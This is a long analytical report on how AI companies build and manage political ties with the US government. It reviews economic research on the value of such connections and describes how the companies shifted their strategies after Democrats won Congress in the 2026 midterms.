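AI companies depend heavily on federal permissions. In Eastmoney's *美国AI巨头打响华盛顿关系战* (2026), Michelle Nie Duncan of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, says the administration has several levers over them, including procurement, supply-chain designations and export controls. She adds that the government is willing to use these levers, and that companies learned the value of good relations from what happened to Anthropic.

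The administration has also bought shares in technology companies. On August 7, 2025, Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his ties to Chinese firms. Tan visited the White House four days later. On August 22, Intel agreed to issue the government 433 million shares, just under 10% of the company, for $8.9 billion, and Trump stopped calling for Tan's resignation. All the money came from grants the Biden administration had already awarded, so Intel gave up stock for money it had expected to receive anyway.

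The government took no board seat at Intel and promised to vote with the board on most matters. It also had respectable reasons to invest, since Intel is the only American company close to making the most advanced chips, and taxpayers will share in any recovery. But the Commerce Department now owns part of one chipmaker while it decides on subsidies and export licences for that company's competitors. Intel warned investors that the stake could hurt sales abroad, which brought in 76% of its revenue.

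The government's share of revenue from chip sales to China is stranger. In August 2025 Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from selling the H20 there, and AMD accepted the same terms for its own chips. In December Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the more powerful H200 in return for 25%. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the administration then imposed a 25% tariff on such chips when they enter the United States on their way from Taiwan to China.

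At 25%, every $10 billion of sales to China would earn the government $2.5 billion. An official who thinks a sale would endanger national security now has to argue against that revenue too. Nvidia has a line of business that exists only while the president allows it. The actual sums have been much smaller, at least at first. Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales in the quarter that ended in October 2025, partly because China discouraged its companies from buying.

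### How hiring ties access to individuals

Anthropic had appointed at least two former Trump officials in 2026 as of October, and OpenAI had appointed at least three, Eastmoney reported. Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first term, joined Anthropic's board in February. Sihao Huang, who had led the AI team in the White House science office, became Anthropic's head of frontier compute strategy in September. OpenAI hired Thomas Lind from the national cyber director's office.

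In June, OpenAI had also hired Dean Ball, the main author of Trump's AI Action Plan, to lead a new policy team (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*). Ball had publicly attacked the administration's treatment of Anthropic a few months earlier, so OpenAI probably didn't hire him just to please the White House. Liddell is a former chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors, which would qualify him for most boards.

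Former officials' knowledge of how policy gets made is useful under any president, but their personal contacts lose value when former colleagues leave office. A company that relies on those contacts will want them to stay in government, which can give it an interest in who wins the next election. Officials who hope for a job at an AI lab also have a reason not to upset it. Huang had coordinated semiconductor policy at the White House before joining a company that needs enormous numbers of chips. Federal law limits how soon former officials may lobby their old agencies, but it doesn't stop them from advising colleagues who do the lobbying.

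The practice isn't unique to this administration. *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (Dardari, 2026) accuses companies of using such hires to get lax rules and lucrative contracts. Anthropic hired several of Biden's former AI advisers, including Ben Buchanan and Tarun Chhabra, which helped convince some Trump officials that it was a Democratic company. Hiring from both parties protects a company better than hiring from one, although each hire may irritate someone.

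### How praise makes criticism costly

In 2016 Altman called Trump "an unacceptable threat to America". By the time he donated to Trump's 2025 inauguration, his company said he wanted to work with Trump at a pivotal moment for AI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman now backs Donald Trump*. People can honestly change their minds about a president, but a chief executive who praises one in public and later criticises him will look as if he didn't mean one of the two statements. A president who values loyalty may also resent the criticism more than he would from a stranger.

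In the leaked memo about OpenAI's Pentagon deal, Amodei wrote that the administration disliked Anthropic partly because it hadn't donated to Trump or offered "dictator-style praise", as he said Altman had. Officials had given other reasons for their actions. But Amodei's apology for the memo suggests that it was too risky for a chief executive to say this, even when his company was already fighting the administration in public.

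Praise is the hardest mechanism to measure because nobody records the criticism executives withhold. OpenAI publicly objected to the staged release of GPT-5.6, so praise doesn't always keep a company quiet.

### Pressure on how models answer

Procurement can affect what a model tells its users. On July 23, 2025, Trump signed the order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which allows agencies to buy only language models that are truthful, including about uncertainty, and that are neutral tools that don't favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). If an agency cancels a contract because a model breaks these rules, the vendor may have to pay for removing it.

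The administration had a fair complaint. In early 2024 Google's image generator produced pictures of historical figures with the wrong race, and Google apologised. A government can reasonably refuse to buy a product that distorts history. The order also says that officials should hesitate to regulate how models behave in the private market, and the White House budget office's December 2025 guidance was mild. It lets vendors comply mostly by documenting things such as how they steer the model and how users can report a biased answer.

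The risk arises because training a separate model for the government is expensive, so a developer that adjusts its model's answers to keep federal customers may well make the same adjustment for everybody. Officials who serve the president judge neutrality, and their idea of a dogma will tend to match his. A Democratic president could keep the clause and replace its example with one that conservatives would hate.

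It isn't clear that the order changed any model. Anthropic published a test of political even-handedness in November 2025, on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, but the company says it has trained Claude to be even-handed since early 2024, before Trump was re-elected. Companies also have commercial reasons to avoid annoying half the country. Researchers could look for an effect by asking the same political questions of models from before and after the order, and of the government and public versions of each. It would be a bad sign if the public versions had moved toward the administration's views on subjects where the evidence hadn't changed.

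### Staff and customers

A company with close relations to a president can also lose people it needs. In late February 2026, as the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic approached, employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, asking their leaders to refuse the same demands on surveillance and autonomous weapons. More than 300 Google employees and over 60 from OpenAI signed before the deadline, and hundreds more signed later. The Google signers were well under 1% of the company's workforce, though many colleagues who agreed may not have wanted to sign.

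The letter didn't stop OpenAI from making its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of the deadline. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware work, resigned over that agreement a week later. The staff may have had more influence on the surveillance terms OpenAI added afterwards, but customers were also complaining then.

The campaign to cancel ChatGPT, known as QuitGPT, had begun earlier that month. One of its main grievances was Brockman's gift to MAGA Inc., which was his family's own money, so the distinction between company and personal giving didn't protect OpenAI from a boycott. The Pentagon agreement then made the campaign much bigger. Americans uninstalled ChatGPT's mobile app 295% more often on February 28 than the day before, according to the analytics firm Sensor Tower. Downloads of Claude rose by 51% the same day, and it reached the top of Apple's American chart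 of free apps.

A large percentage jump in one day's uninstalls can mean few lost users if the usual number is low. The organisers said that over 1.5 million people had taken part, including people who only signed up or shared a message. Even if every participant had cancelled a subscription, OpenAI would have lost about 3% of its roughly 50 million paying subscribers, and the true figure must be lower. OpenAI hasn't published how many subscribers it lost, so nobody outside the company can say how many came back. Economists have found longer-lasting damage at Tesla, but Elon Musk was much more involved in politics than any other AI executive.

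### What research finds about regulatory capture

Political entanglement gives the government influence over a company. Regulatory capture is the reverse, but the same meetings, gifts and hires can produce either one.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed numbers on AI. It tests information capture, the theory that companies gain control over regulators by burying them in technical material. The study collected public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, discarded very short and duplicate ones, and used a language model to extract the sources cited in the remaining 2,664.

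Businesses supplied less evidence than most other organisations. In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it had not yet passed peer review, compared with 39% for universities. Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone offer little support for the theory.

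These data cover only comments on public dockets, which are the most visible way to influence a rule and so the least likely place to find capture. They would not include the comments companies made in private on the White House framework for new models. Counting citations also can't show whether officials followed the advice. Tran and colleagues describe mixed results from earlier research on that question. Some studies of federal rulemaking found that businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules. But in a study of 854 rules from 2017 to 2023, about two thirds of the comments that agencies cited led to no change in the binding text.

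People who work on AI policy worry more about the less visible channels. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials consider, thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, and ten mentioned influence over academic research. These are informed opinions, so they can't show how often capture happens.

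Some apparent capture might be an alliance between companies and politicians. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that both gain from the claim that safety rules would make America lose the AI race to China, because it gives politicians a simple story and helps companies avoid oversight. He thinks the claim is false, partly because technical leads don't last. He cites the performance gap between American and Chinese models, which shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. If he is right about the motives, neither side had to capture the other. But officials can sincerely believe in the race, and the fact that an industry likes a policy doesn't prove that the industry caused it.

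### The case for lobbying

Companies have a good reply to much of this. Lobbying gives officials technical knowledge they often lack. In a survey that Tran and colleagues cite, 115 former regulators at the Environmental Protection Agency said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. If AI companies stopped lobbying, officials would still hear from utilities, chipmakers and other interested parties, but they would know less about the models.

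The First Amendment protects the right of companies, as well as citizens, to petition the government. It also protected Anthropic when Judge Lin ruled that officials had retaliated against the company for its speech. A law that let officials punish companies for lobbying would make it easier to punish them for criticism too.

This argument defends lobbying better than it defends the other payments. A lobbyist who explains how a rule would affect training runs gives an official useful information about AI, which a $25 million gift for a ballroom doesn't. The right to petition also doesn't include a right to do so in secret. The Supreme Court upheld disclosure requirements for lobbyists in 1954, and Congress could extend similar requirements to gifts for presidential projects. Campaign Legal Center goes further and wants the rulings that allow unlimited corporate spending on elections overturned.

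### Signs an outsider can check

The most useful sign of political entanglement is probably that a company gets special treatment, rather than benefiting from rules that also help its competitors. A faster grid study helps every developer in the region. Nvidia's export terms and Intel's share sale, by contrast, were deals with individual companies, and an official who grants such a deal can usually withdraw it.

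An outsider can then ask how much of the company's income a single official could cut off. Anthropic's Pentagon contract accounted for very little of its income, although the attempted boycott by defence contractors showed how quickly officials could put more at risk. A single official could cut off nearly all of Nvidia's income from China.

A company's payments are easier to judge when compared with what it gave under the previous president. A company that gives each new president $1 million is following a custom, but one that gives ten or twenty times as much to the current president's project should be able to explain why and be willing to publish the amount when it makes the gift. Starting in January, a Democratic Congress may question the ballroom donors who kept quiet about their gifts.

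Public disagreement is evidence that a company is not politically entangled if it concerns something the president cares about and the company repeats it after officials object. Amodei did this on chip exports. A polite objection to a policy the White House was about to drop would be much weaker evidence.

Silence is harder to interpret, because a company may have no view or may be objecting in private. Its past lobbying disclosures can help, because they list the subjects it raised with officials. If a big corporate buyer of renewable power lobbied for wind under Biden and then stopped when Trump began blocking wind farms, even though it needed more electricity than before, fear of the president would be a better explanation than a change in its business.

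## Do political connections pay, and for how long?

Companies that give money to a president's projects or hire his former aides presumably expect to benefit. Economists have found that companies with friends in government are often worth more while those friends hold office and less once they leave. The effect ranges from perhaps a fifth of a company's value in a dictatorship to less than 1% in most American studies.

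The value of political connections is hard to measure because connected companies are usually larger than others and sell more to the government. A talented chief executive might both raise profits and get invited to the White House, so anyone who simply compared profits would mistake the effect of the executive's talent for an effect of the connection. Connected companies may also spend most of what they gain on keeping their connections, in which case their profits would look ordinary even if the connections were very valuable.

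### Share prices and Suharto's health

Economists often get around these problems with an event study, which looks at share prices in the few days after news that changes the value of a connection. They estimate how a company's shares would normally have moved, given what the market did, and subtract that from the actual movement to get the abnormal return. If a share normally moves in line with the market, and it falls 3% on a day when the market falls 1%, its abnormal return is −2%. Adding up these returns over several days gives a cumulative abnormal return, and averaging over many companies cancels out most unrelated news.

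A company's management rarely changes from one day to the next, so it can't explain a sudden gap between connected and unconnected companies. But the method only works if the news surprised investors and nothing else that week affected the two groups differently. It also measures what investors think a connection is worth, and they may be wrong.

The best-known example comes from Indonesia under President Suharto, who ruled for three decades. *Estimating the Value of Political Connections* (Fisman, 2001) used a consulting firm's ratings of how much the 25 largest business groups depended on political connections, from one (least) to five (most). Companies tied to Suharto's children scored five. Six times between 1995 and 1997, rumours about Suharto's health reached the Jakarta stock exchange, and each time, among the 79 companies in the sample, shares in the more dependent ones did worse.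 The gap was largest in July 1996, when each extra point on the scale cost a company about 0.95% of its value, or almost 4% between companies rated one and those rated five.

Fisman found no such gap between dependent companies and others in the week after Indonesia floated its currency in August 1997, or after large falls in the American stock market. This suggests that dependent companies were not just more sensitive to bad news.

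The rumours only made Suharto's departure more likely, so the market's reaction to them reflected only part of the connections' value. To estimate the full value, Fisman asked investment bankers how far the market would have fallen if Suharto had died suddenly. Their most common answer was 20%. If so, the most dependent companies would have lost about 23 percentage points more than the least dependent. Fisman warns that this estimate goes far beyond the range of his data. Suharto's actual fall in 1998 couldn't confirm or refute it, because it came amid riots and a currency collapse, and his successor was an ally.

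### Meetings at the White House

The Obama administration published its visitor logs. *All the president's friends* (Brown and Huang, 2020) matched the names in them to executives of companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium and small American companies, and found 2,401 meetings with officials between 2009 and 2015. Over the twelve days around a meeting, the company's shares rose by an average of 0.38% more than expected, which is $38 million for a company worth $10 billion.

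The gain was 0.51% for companies that had given more to Obama's campaign than to his opponent's, and 0.27% for the others. So companies may have benefited from meeting the president's officials even if they hadn't supported him, though supporters seem to have benefited more.

In a 2017 working paper, Brown and Huang found no clear gain when visits were cancelled, which suggests that the meetings themselves mattered, and that executives weren't just seeking them when they already had good news coming. They also found that in the three days after Trump's surprise victory in 2016, companies with access to the Obama White House did about 0.70% worse than similar companies without it. Investors may partly have been reacting to Trump's policies, though, if companies close to Obama tended to be in businesses that Trump was likely to hurt.

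After meetings, companies won more government contracts and seemed to get gentler treatment from regulators. In the working paper, the contracts explained only about a tenth of the rise in share prices, so investors must have expected most of the benefit to come in other ways.

Other American results are mixed. Fisman and colleagues later studied personal ties to Vice President Dick Cheney and found that their value was indistinguishable from zero. Another team found large gains for financial companies connected to Timothy Geithner when Obama chose him as Treasury Secretary during the 2008 financial crisis. Connections probably matter most when officials must make big decisions quickly and with few rules, as they did with the banks in 2008 and with frontier models in June 2026.

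Nobody could repeat the White House study for Trump's first term, because his administration stopped publishing its visitor logs. The economists complained in NFOIC's *Scholars* that this left the public "in the dark".

### What lobbyists lose when a senator leaves

Much of Washington's lobbying business consists of former officials selling what they learned in government or access to the people they met there. To separate the two, *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) follows lobbyists who had once worked for a member of Congress. When a senator leaves office, a former aide keeps their knowledge of health policy or the budget process but loses a contact in power.

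Between 1998 and 2008, lobbyists who were former aides to senators lost an average of 24% of their revenue when their senator left office, or about $182,000 a year for the typical lobbyist. Their revenue hadn't been falling beforehand, and it was still 20% lower three years later. The loss was larger if the senator had sat on a powerful committee. It was 36% for the Finance Committee, while lobbyists whose senator had sat on neither of the two main money committees had no detectable loss. For former aides to House members, the average effect was too small to distinguish from zero, although those tied to the House's tax-writing committee lost 35%.

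These figures come from only 88 lobbyists whose senators left the Senate, and they measure what clients paid rather than the benefits they received. But they give an idea of how quickly a former official's contacts can lose their value.

Clients also pay for lobbyists' expertise, but less than for their connections. In *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014) used federal lobbying records from 1999 to 2008, which identify about 37,000 lobbyists. They treated lobbyists as connected to the politicians they donated to, and as experts if they worked on a narrow range of issues. Clients paid 8–10% more for a team that included someone with a relevant connection, but only 3–5% more for a team with a relevant expert. When they estimated each lobbyist's own contribution to the price, experts earned no premium. Lobbyists also tended to follow their politicians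 to new subjects. If a legislator moved from a health committee to a defence committee, for example, connected lobbyists became more likely to work on defence.

The value of a lobbyist's connections depended on which party held power. Republican lobbyists earned up to 30% more than Democratic ones when Republicans controlled both the White House and Congress.

About 26% of the experts connected to a politician belonged to the other party, compared with about 17% of the non-experts. Politicians seem more willing to hear from the other side when the person knows the subject well. An AI company that offers officials useful technical knowledge may therefore keep more of its access after an election than one that relies mainly on friendship.

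### Companies tied to the losing side

A company whose political allies lose power may end up worse off than one that never had allies. *Contingent political capital and international alliances* (Siegel, 2007) studied how often South Korean companies formed alliances with foreign ones. Companies tied to the government through elite social networks formed more, and companies tied to its political enemies formed fewer. An unexpected change of government could quickly turn a harmful tie into a useful one. Siegel describes rival networks that denied each other's companies resources and sometimes resorted to expropriation or sabotage.

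Favouritism can also spread to companies the government doesn't control. After South Korea's 2007 presidential election, private banks appointed executives who had attended the same school or university as the new president, according to *The Rise of a Network*. Those banks then lent more, and at lower interest rates, to companies whose chief executives belonged to the same network.

In Indonesia, companies with strong ties to Suharto suffered for years after he fell. *Political relationships, global financing, and corporate transparency* (Leuz and Oberholzer-Gee, 2006) found that these companies had been less likely than others to issue shares or bonds abroad while he was in power. They had less need to because state-owned banks gave them cheap loans, and foreign investors would have scrutinized them. After Suharto fell, they struggled to build ties with the new government and performed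 worse than other companies. They then raised more money abroad.

*Transactional and Relational Approaches to Political Connections and the Cost of Debt* (Arifin, Hasan and Kabir, 2020), also a study of Indonesia, comes closest to testing a policy of working with each government in turn. It compared companies that updated their ties to match whoever governed with companies that stuck to the same politicians. Those that updated their ties borrowed more cheaply, especially if they were in financial trouble. Long-standing ties helped only when the company's allies took power.

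This supports flexibility, but not necessarily productive engagement. A company can build ties with each new government by offering sensible advice or by flattering and paying it, and a lender may not care which. Companies that manage to switch sides may also be better run.

### American companies under Trump

The clearest American evidence of a penalty for backing the president's opponents comes from Trump's first term, when companies could apply for exemptions from his tariffs on Chinese goods. The economists Veljko Fotak, Hye Seung Lee, William Megginson and Jesus Salas examined about 7,000 applications and wrote in ProMarket that officials approved 1,022, or roughly one in seven. Companies that had given to Republicans were more likely to succeed, and those that had given to Democrats were much less likely to, Ward (2024) reported in *Analysts*.

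Gifts to Democrats reduced a company's chances of an exemption, which the quality of its lawyers can't easily explain. A company with better lawyers might both donate more and write better applications, but good lawyers would help donors to either party. Salas told Lehigh University that the biggest surprise was that "the U.S. government was punishing firms that contribute to Democrats". An exemption was worth about $51 million to a typical company in the sample, whose shares were worth $10 billion in total. The average gain from a White House meeting was similar.

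Investors expected more favouritism in Trump's second term. Koch and Schiereck (2025), in *How CEO donations drive stock prices*, found that in the five days after the 2024 election, the share prices of companies whose chief executives' donations leaned Republican did 3.5 percentage points better than those of companies whose chief executives' donations leaned Democratic. They attribute the gap to the benefits and risks investors saw in a chief executive's alignment with Trump. But Republican executives are probably more common in industries such as oil, which investors expected Trump to help anyway, so some of the gap may have little to do with personal loyalty.

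It's much harder to say what connected companies have received since then. *Trump's Corporate Favor Factory* (Moore, October 2025) lists government favours to more than 150 top donors to the inauguration and the White House ballroom. The list can be used to find cases worth investigating, but it doesn't compare the donors with similar companies that gave nothing, so we can't tell from it how many would have got the same treatment anyway.

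The second-term tariffs are difficult to study for a related reason. The administration has made many exemptions by amending Trump's executive orders. WBHM's *Trump grants tariff breaks to 'politically connected' companies, Senate Dems say* describes a letter in which the Democratic senators Ron Wyden and Chris Van Hollen called this process "opaque". The article also quotes the reply that companies benefit "whether or not they have a good relationship with the administration". Apple's Tim Cook had courted Trump personally, and smartphones got an exemption, but it covered Apple's competitors too. Researchers could compare approved applications with rejected ones in the first term, but an exemption for a whole class of products leaves no rejected applicants to compare.

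A company can also lose its political connection while its ally is still in power. Elon Musk was Trump's largest donor in 2024 and worked in his White House until May 2025. On June 5, 2025, the two men fell out in public, and Trump threatened to end the government contracts of Musk's companies. Tesla's shares fell 14% that day, which cost its shareholders about $150 billion.

### Tesla's lost sales

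Customers can punish a company for its politics even while its political allies are in power. Economists had an unusually good chance to measure this with Elon Musk, because he moved sharply to the right while selling Teslas, which were especially popular with Democrats.

*The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales* (Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues, 2025) uses monthly car registrations to compare how Tesla's sales changed in more Democratic and more Republican American counties. Sales in Democratic counties began to diverge in October 2022, the month Musk bought Twitter, according to Axios' *Musk's political foray cost Tesla huge sales, Yale study finds* (2025). The paper estimates that without this partisan effect, Tesla would have sold 1 million to 1.26 million more cars by April 2025, an increase of 67–83%. It also estimates that the effect raised other carmakers' sales of electric and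 hybrid cars by 17–22%.

The main doubt about this estimate is whether Tesla's sales would have followed similar paths in both kinds of county without Musk's politics. Democratic areas buy more electric cars, so new competitors might have hurt Tesla most there anyway. The estimate also covers only sales, not whatever Tesla gained from Musk's influence in Washington. But the estimated loss is many times larger than the typical gains from White House meetings or tariff exemptions, so Tesla probably still lost more than it gained even if the true loss was half as large.

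### Which findings apply to AI companies?

Suharto's Indonesia is a poor guide to how much an American AI company could gain or lose, because Suharto had ruled for decades and courts did little to restrain him. In the United States, when Hegseth tried to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor, a judge suspended the ban within a month. The Indonesian and Korean results are more useful as evidence that ties to one side can become a liability. They may also apply to Nvidia's sales to China.

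The tariff research is closer to the AI companies' situation because it concerns the same president and officials who could grant or refuse a valuable permission to one company at a time, much as they now do with export licences. The lobbying studies also apply fairly well to AI companies' recent hires from the White House. But Blanes i Vidal and colleagues caution that people who worked in federal agencies may rely more on expertise than former congressional aides do.

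How well the Tesla result applies to AI companies depends on their customers. People can cancel a ChatGPT subscription in a minute but buy a car only every several years, so a chatbot company could lose customers and win them back faster than a carmaker. Companies that buy AI for their employees probably care less about a chief executive's politics and more about whether officials might punish them for using the product. Anthropic's customers worried about this in March 2026.

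An event study is unlikely to measure the value of a single AI company's political connections. A share that typically moves 2% a day will move about 7% over twelve days for unrelated reasons, so an economist would need about 1,400 meetings to detect an average gain of 0.38% per meeting. OpenAI and Anthropic also had no publicly traded shares during the Pentagon dispute.

### An illustration: partisan ties against even-handed engagement

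Suppose a company can either tie itself to one party or work even-handedly with whichever party governs. The tie is worth +10 a year when that party holds the White House and −15 when it doesn't. Even-handed engagement is worth +4 a year either way. These numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

If the company's party has a probability *p* of governing, the partisan tie is worth an average of 10*p* − 15(1 − *p*), or 25*p* − 15, a year. This is more than 4 only if *p* is above 76%. At even odds, the partisan tie loses an average of 2.5 a year.

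American parties rarely have a 76% chance of keeping the White House. In the nineteen presidential elections from 1952 to 2024, the party in power won eight, or 42%. But the threshold moves a lot with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Chance of governing above which the partisan tie is better |
|---|---|
| None | 76% |
| The partisan tie yields +20 in power | 54% |
| The partisan tie costs only 5 out of power | 60% |
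| Even-handed engagement yields nothing | 60% |
| The company's party punishes neutral companies, so even-handed engagement yields −5 when that party governs | 56% |
| In any year when its party governs, the company has a one in five chance of being out of favour, which yields −15 instead of +10 | 95% |

A president who demands loyalty makes partisanship more attractive, but the same president may also turn on his friends often, which makes it much less attractive.

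Trump has about two years left in office, so a company that sided with him would be ahead by 6 a year until January 2029, or 12 in total. If both parties are equally likely to win the next election, the company can then expect to fall behind by 6.5 a year, which would erase its lead in less than two years. That should matter to a company that expects to exist for decades, but it may not matter to one that believes the race to build advanced AI will be over by 2029. Some AI executives seem to believe something like this.

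The hardest strategy for even-handed engagement to beat is supporting whoever is in power and changing sides after each defeat. Suppose a company that does this needs one year to win over a new president, loses 15 in that year, and then gains 10 in each of the other three years of the term. It averages +3.75 a year under the party it used to oppose, almost as much as the even-handed company, and +10 a year under its original party. It would do better than the even-handed company as long as its original party had more than a 4% chance of governing. If winning over a new president takes two years, that threshold rises to 52%.

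So the commercial case for being even-handed depends heavily on how quickly a company can change sides. Some Indonesian borrowers updated their political ties, which suggests that some companies can do it. But Suharto's closest allies struggled, and lobbyists were still earning a fifth less three years after their senator left office. AI executives who have praised one president on camera, or given millions to his super PAC, would probably take longer than most to change sides.

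## What happens when the other party gains power?

In November 2026, after AI companies had spent two years working with a Republican government, voters gave Democrats both chambers of Congress. Donald Trump remains president until January 2029, so the companies have to deal with both parties.

### The result

By December 4, the Associated Press had called 260 of the 435 House seats for Democrats (Lee, *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*, 2026). Republicans had at least 173. The last two seats, both in Louisiana, go to runoffs on December 12 (Skinner, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*, 2026). No party has won a House majority this large since 1990.

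Democrats and their allies will also hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats, nine more than they have now. The last Senate race ended on November 17, as Altimari and Lesniewski reported in *Mary Peltola unseats Republican Sen. Dan Sullivan in Alaska* (2026). The new Congress convenes on January 3.

AI was one of several issues in the 2026 midterms. Morrison Foerster's *What a Democratic Congress Means for Oversight in 2027* (2026) cites exit polls in which 57% of voters believed AI would do more harm than good. But about nine in ten called corruption a major factor in their vote, and three in four thought the economy was in bad shape. Franzen's *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (2026) found no single Democratic mandate on AI.

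Investors seem to have expected trouble anyway. Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the vote, according to Klaassen, Klonick and Smith. Since the whole sector fell, the drop doesn't show whether investors feared stricter rules or thought particular companies had lost useful allies in government.

### What a Democratic Congress can and can't do

On election night Trump posted a single word, "VETO". Overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers, which Democrats don't have:

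| Action | Votes needed | Can Democrats do it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Subpoena a company | A committee majority, or just the chair under some committees' rules | Yes |
| Reject a president's nominee | A Senate majority | Yes |
| Refuse to fund a programme | A majority in either chamber | Yes, at the risk of a government shutdown |
| Impeach an official | A House majority | Yes, but removal takes 67 senators, including at least 11 Republicans |
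| Pass an ordinary bill | A House majority and, in practice, 60 senators | No, they need four Republican senators |
| Override a veto | 290 House members and 67 senators, if all vote | No, they need at least 28 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators |

Democrats could abolish the Senate's 60-vote rule, but that would gain them little while Trump can veto whatever they pass. They would have a better chance of enacting AI provisions by attaching them to bills that a president can hardly refuse, such as the annual defence authorisation, in which Congress is already debating export controls. Carlos Uriarte, a partner at the law firm Morrison Foerster, suggested in *Democrats Prep DOJ Subpoenas, Oversight Tools With Majority Win* (2026) that Congress could also make some national security funding conditional on officials complying with its requests for information.

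Trump's AI orders, the export licences and the unpublished framework for new models all remain in place after the election until he, a court or a new law changes them. Morrison Foerster thinks comprehensive AI legislation is unlikely and expects hearings instead, while Klaassen and her co-authors think the midterms could bring a federal standard. Such a standard would probably have to give Trump limits on state AI laws and Democrats binding safety duties. The House draft from Trahan and Obernolte suggests that some members of both parties are willing to negotiate.

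The size of the majority also affects lobbying. Michele Swers, a political scientist at Georgetown University, told Lee that in a narrowly divided House, small groups can "wield a lot of influence". House Democrats can lose about 40 of their members and still pass a bill, so a company can no longer block a bill by winning over a handful of Democrats.

### How companies moved, and when

The dates below are when each move became public, which may be later than the decision behind it.

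| Date in 2026 | Company | Move |
|---|---|---|
| Early September | Meta and others | Courting Democrats and hiring advisers on possible investigations |
| October 8 | Anthropic | Recruiting for a programme to advise presidential candidates of both parties |
| October 17 | Meta | Got back $25 million of the $65 million it had put into the midterms |
| October 21 | Meta | Its Republican policy chief announced that he was leaving |
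| October 31 | Meta | Assembled a political team drawn from both parties |
| November 1 | OpenAI | Revealed a policy programme it had been preparing since August |
| **November 3** | | **Election day** |
| November 12 | Palantir | Its chief executive called himself a progressive |
| November 20 | SpaceX | Hired five lobbyists with Democratic ties |

Most of these moves came before the vote, but that doesn't show they were standing policy, because companies can react to polls before an election. *Meta und Co. kommen bei den Demokraten angekrochen* (Knuchel, 2026) described companies courting Democrats two months before election day, and by October forecasters expected Democrats to do well. What each company did when Democrats were weak is more revealing.

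Meta's record is mixed. contributions.fyi's *Meta Platforms, Inc* shows that from 2021 to 2026 the company's political action committee split its gifts to current members of Congress almost evenly, with 46% going to Democrats and 52% to Republicans. This suggests a standing policy, though the gifts came to only $663,200, about 1% of what Meta put into the midterms. Its senior appointments followed the party in power more closely. Meta promoted Joel Kaplan, a Republican, to run its global policy weeks before Trump's second inauguration. *Meta shifts policy chief ahead of US midterm elections* (Hoffman, 2026) reported that he announced his departure two weeks before the midterms. *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026) reported the refund in the same week.

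Meta's new team still includes Republicans, though. *Meta hires bipartisan political team* (Hutchinson, 2026) lists seven people whom Meta hired or promoted. Three had worked for Democrats, including a longtime aide to Representative Jim Clyburn, and four for Republicans, including a senior official from Trump's 2024 campaign. Meta was apparently building ties to Democrats while keeping its ties to Republicans.

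According to VandeHei and Allen, OpenAI's programme has four parts: mandatory safeguards for the most powerful systems, which the company calls "speed limits"; promises to communities near data centers; help for workers and new businesses; and American leadership on global standards. It combines new and repackaged proposals. Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, called the election an "electoral portal from one era to the next". OpenAI is also aiming the programme at possible 2028 presidential candidates.

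Anthropic is also preparing for the 2028 election. It advertised for someone to "map the prospective fields in both parties" and teach candidates about AI policy "on equal terms", as Forlini reported in *Anthropic launching 'presidential engagement' effort ahead of 2028 election* (2026). The plan looks more like a standing policy than the other moves, because it covers both parties and doesn't depend on who won in November. But Anthropic also had the most to gain from a new president, since it was still fighting the Pentagon in court. Bruce Freed of the Center for Political Accountability, a nonpartisan group, saw the plan as an effort to shape or stave off regulation.

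The team that briefs candidates will also run Anthropic's political funding, so candidates may find it hard to treat the briefings as neutral education. Anthropic could easily reduce this problem by giving the two jobs to separate teams and publishing its briefing materials.

The moves after the vote look more like reactions. Radauskas reported in *Palantir CEO Alex Karp courts Democrats as AI scrutiny looms* (2026) that Karp described himself as a progressive after spending years close to Trump. The label isn't wholly new, because Karp supported Kamala Harris in 2024. But Palantir supplies software to ICE, and Karp brought up the label nine days after the election, when Democrats were preparing to investigate companies whose products had supported immigration enforcement.

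Williams (2026) reports in *SpaceX Lobbyists With Democratic Ties Hired Ahead of Probes* that SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, hired its five lobbyists from a bipartisan firm as Democrats planned to investigate his businesses.

### What Democrats say they will investigate

Robert Garcia, who will chair the House Oversight Committee, responded to the results with "Lawyer up". Ron Wyden, who is in line to chair the Senate Finance Committee, wrote "Subpoenas."

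Nvidia faces the most specific threat. Democrats had already begun to investigate the Commerce Department's approval of its chip sales to China. WilmerHale expects lawmakers to ask how officials made the licensing decisions and whether political or industry pressure played a part. On November 23, after Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, the incoming House speaker, Hakeem Jeffries, promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation". He accused Nvidia of "business malfeasance" and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick of "corrupt abuse of power" (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). The accusations come from political opponents who haven't yet seen the internal records.

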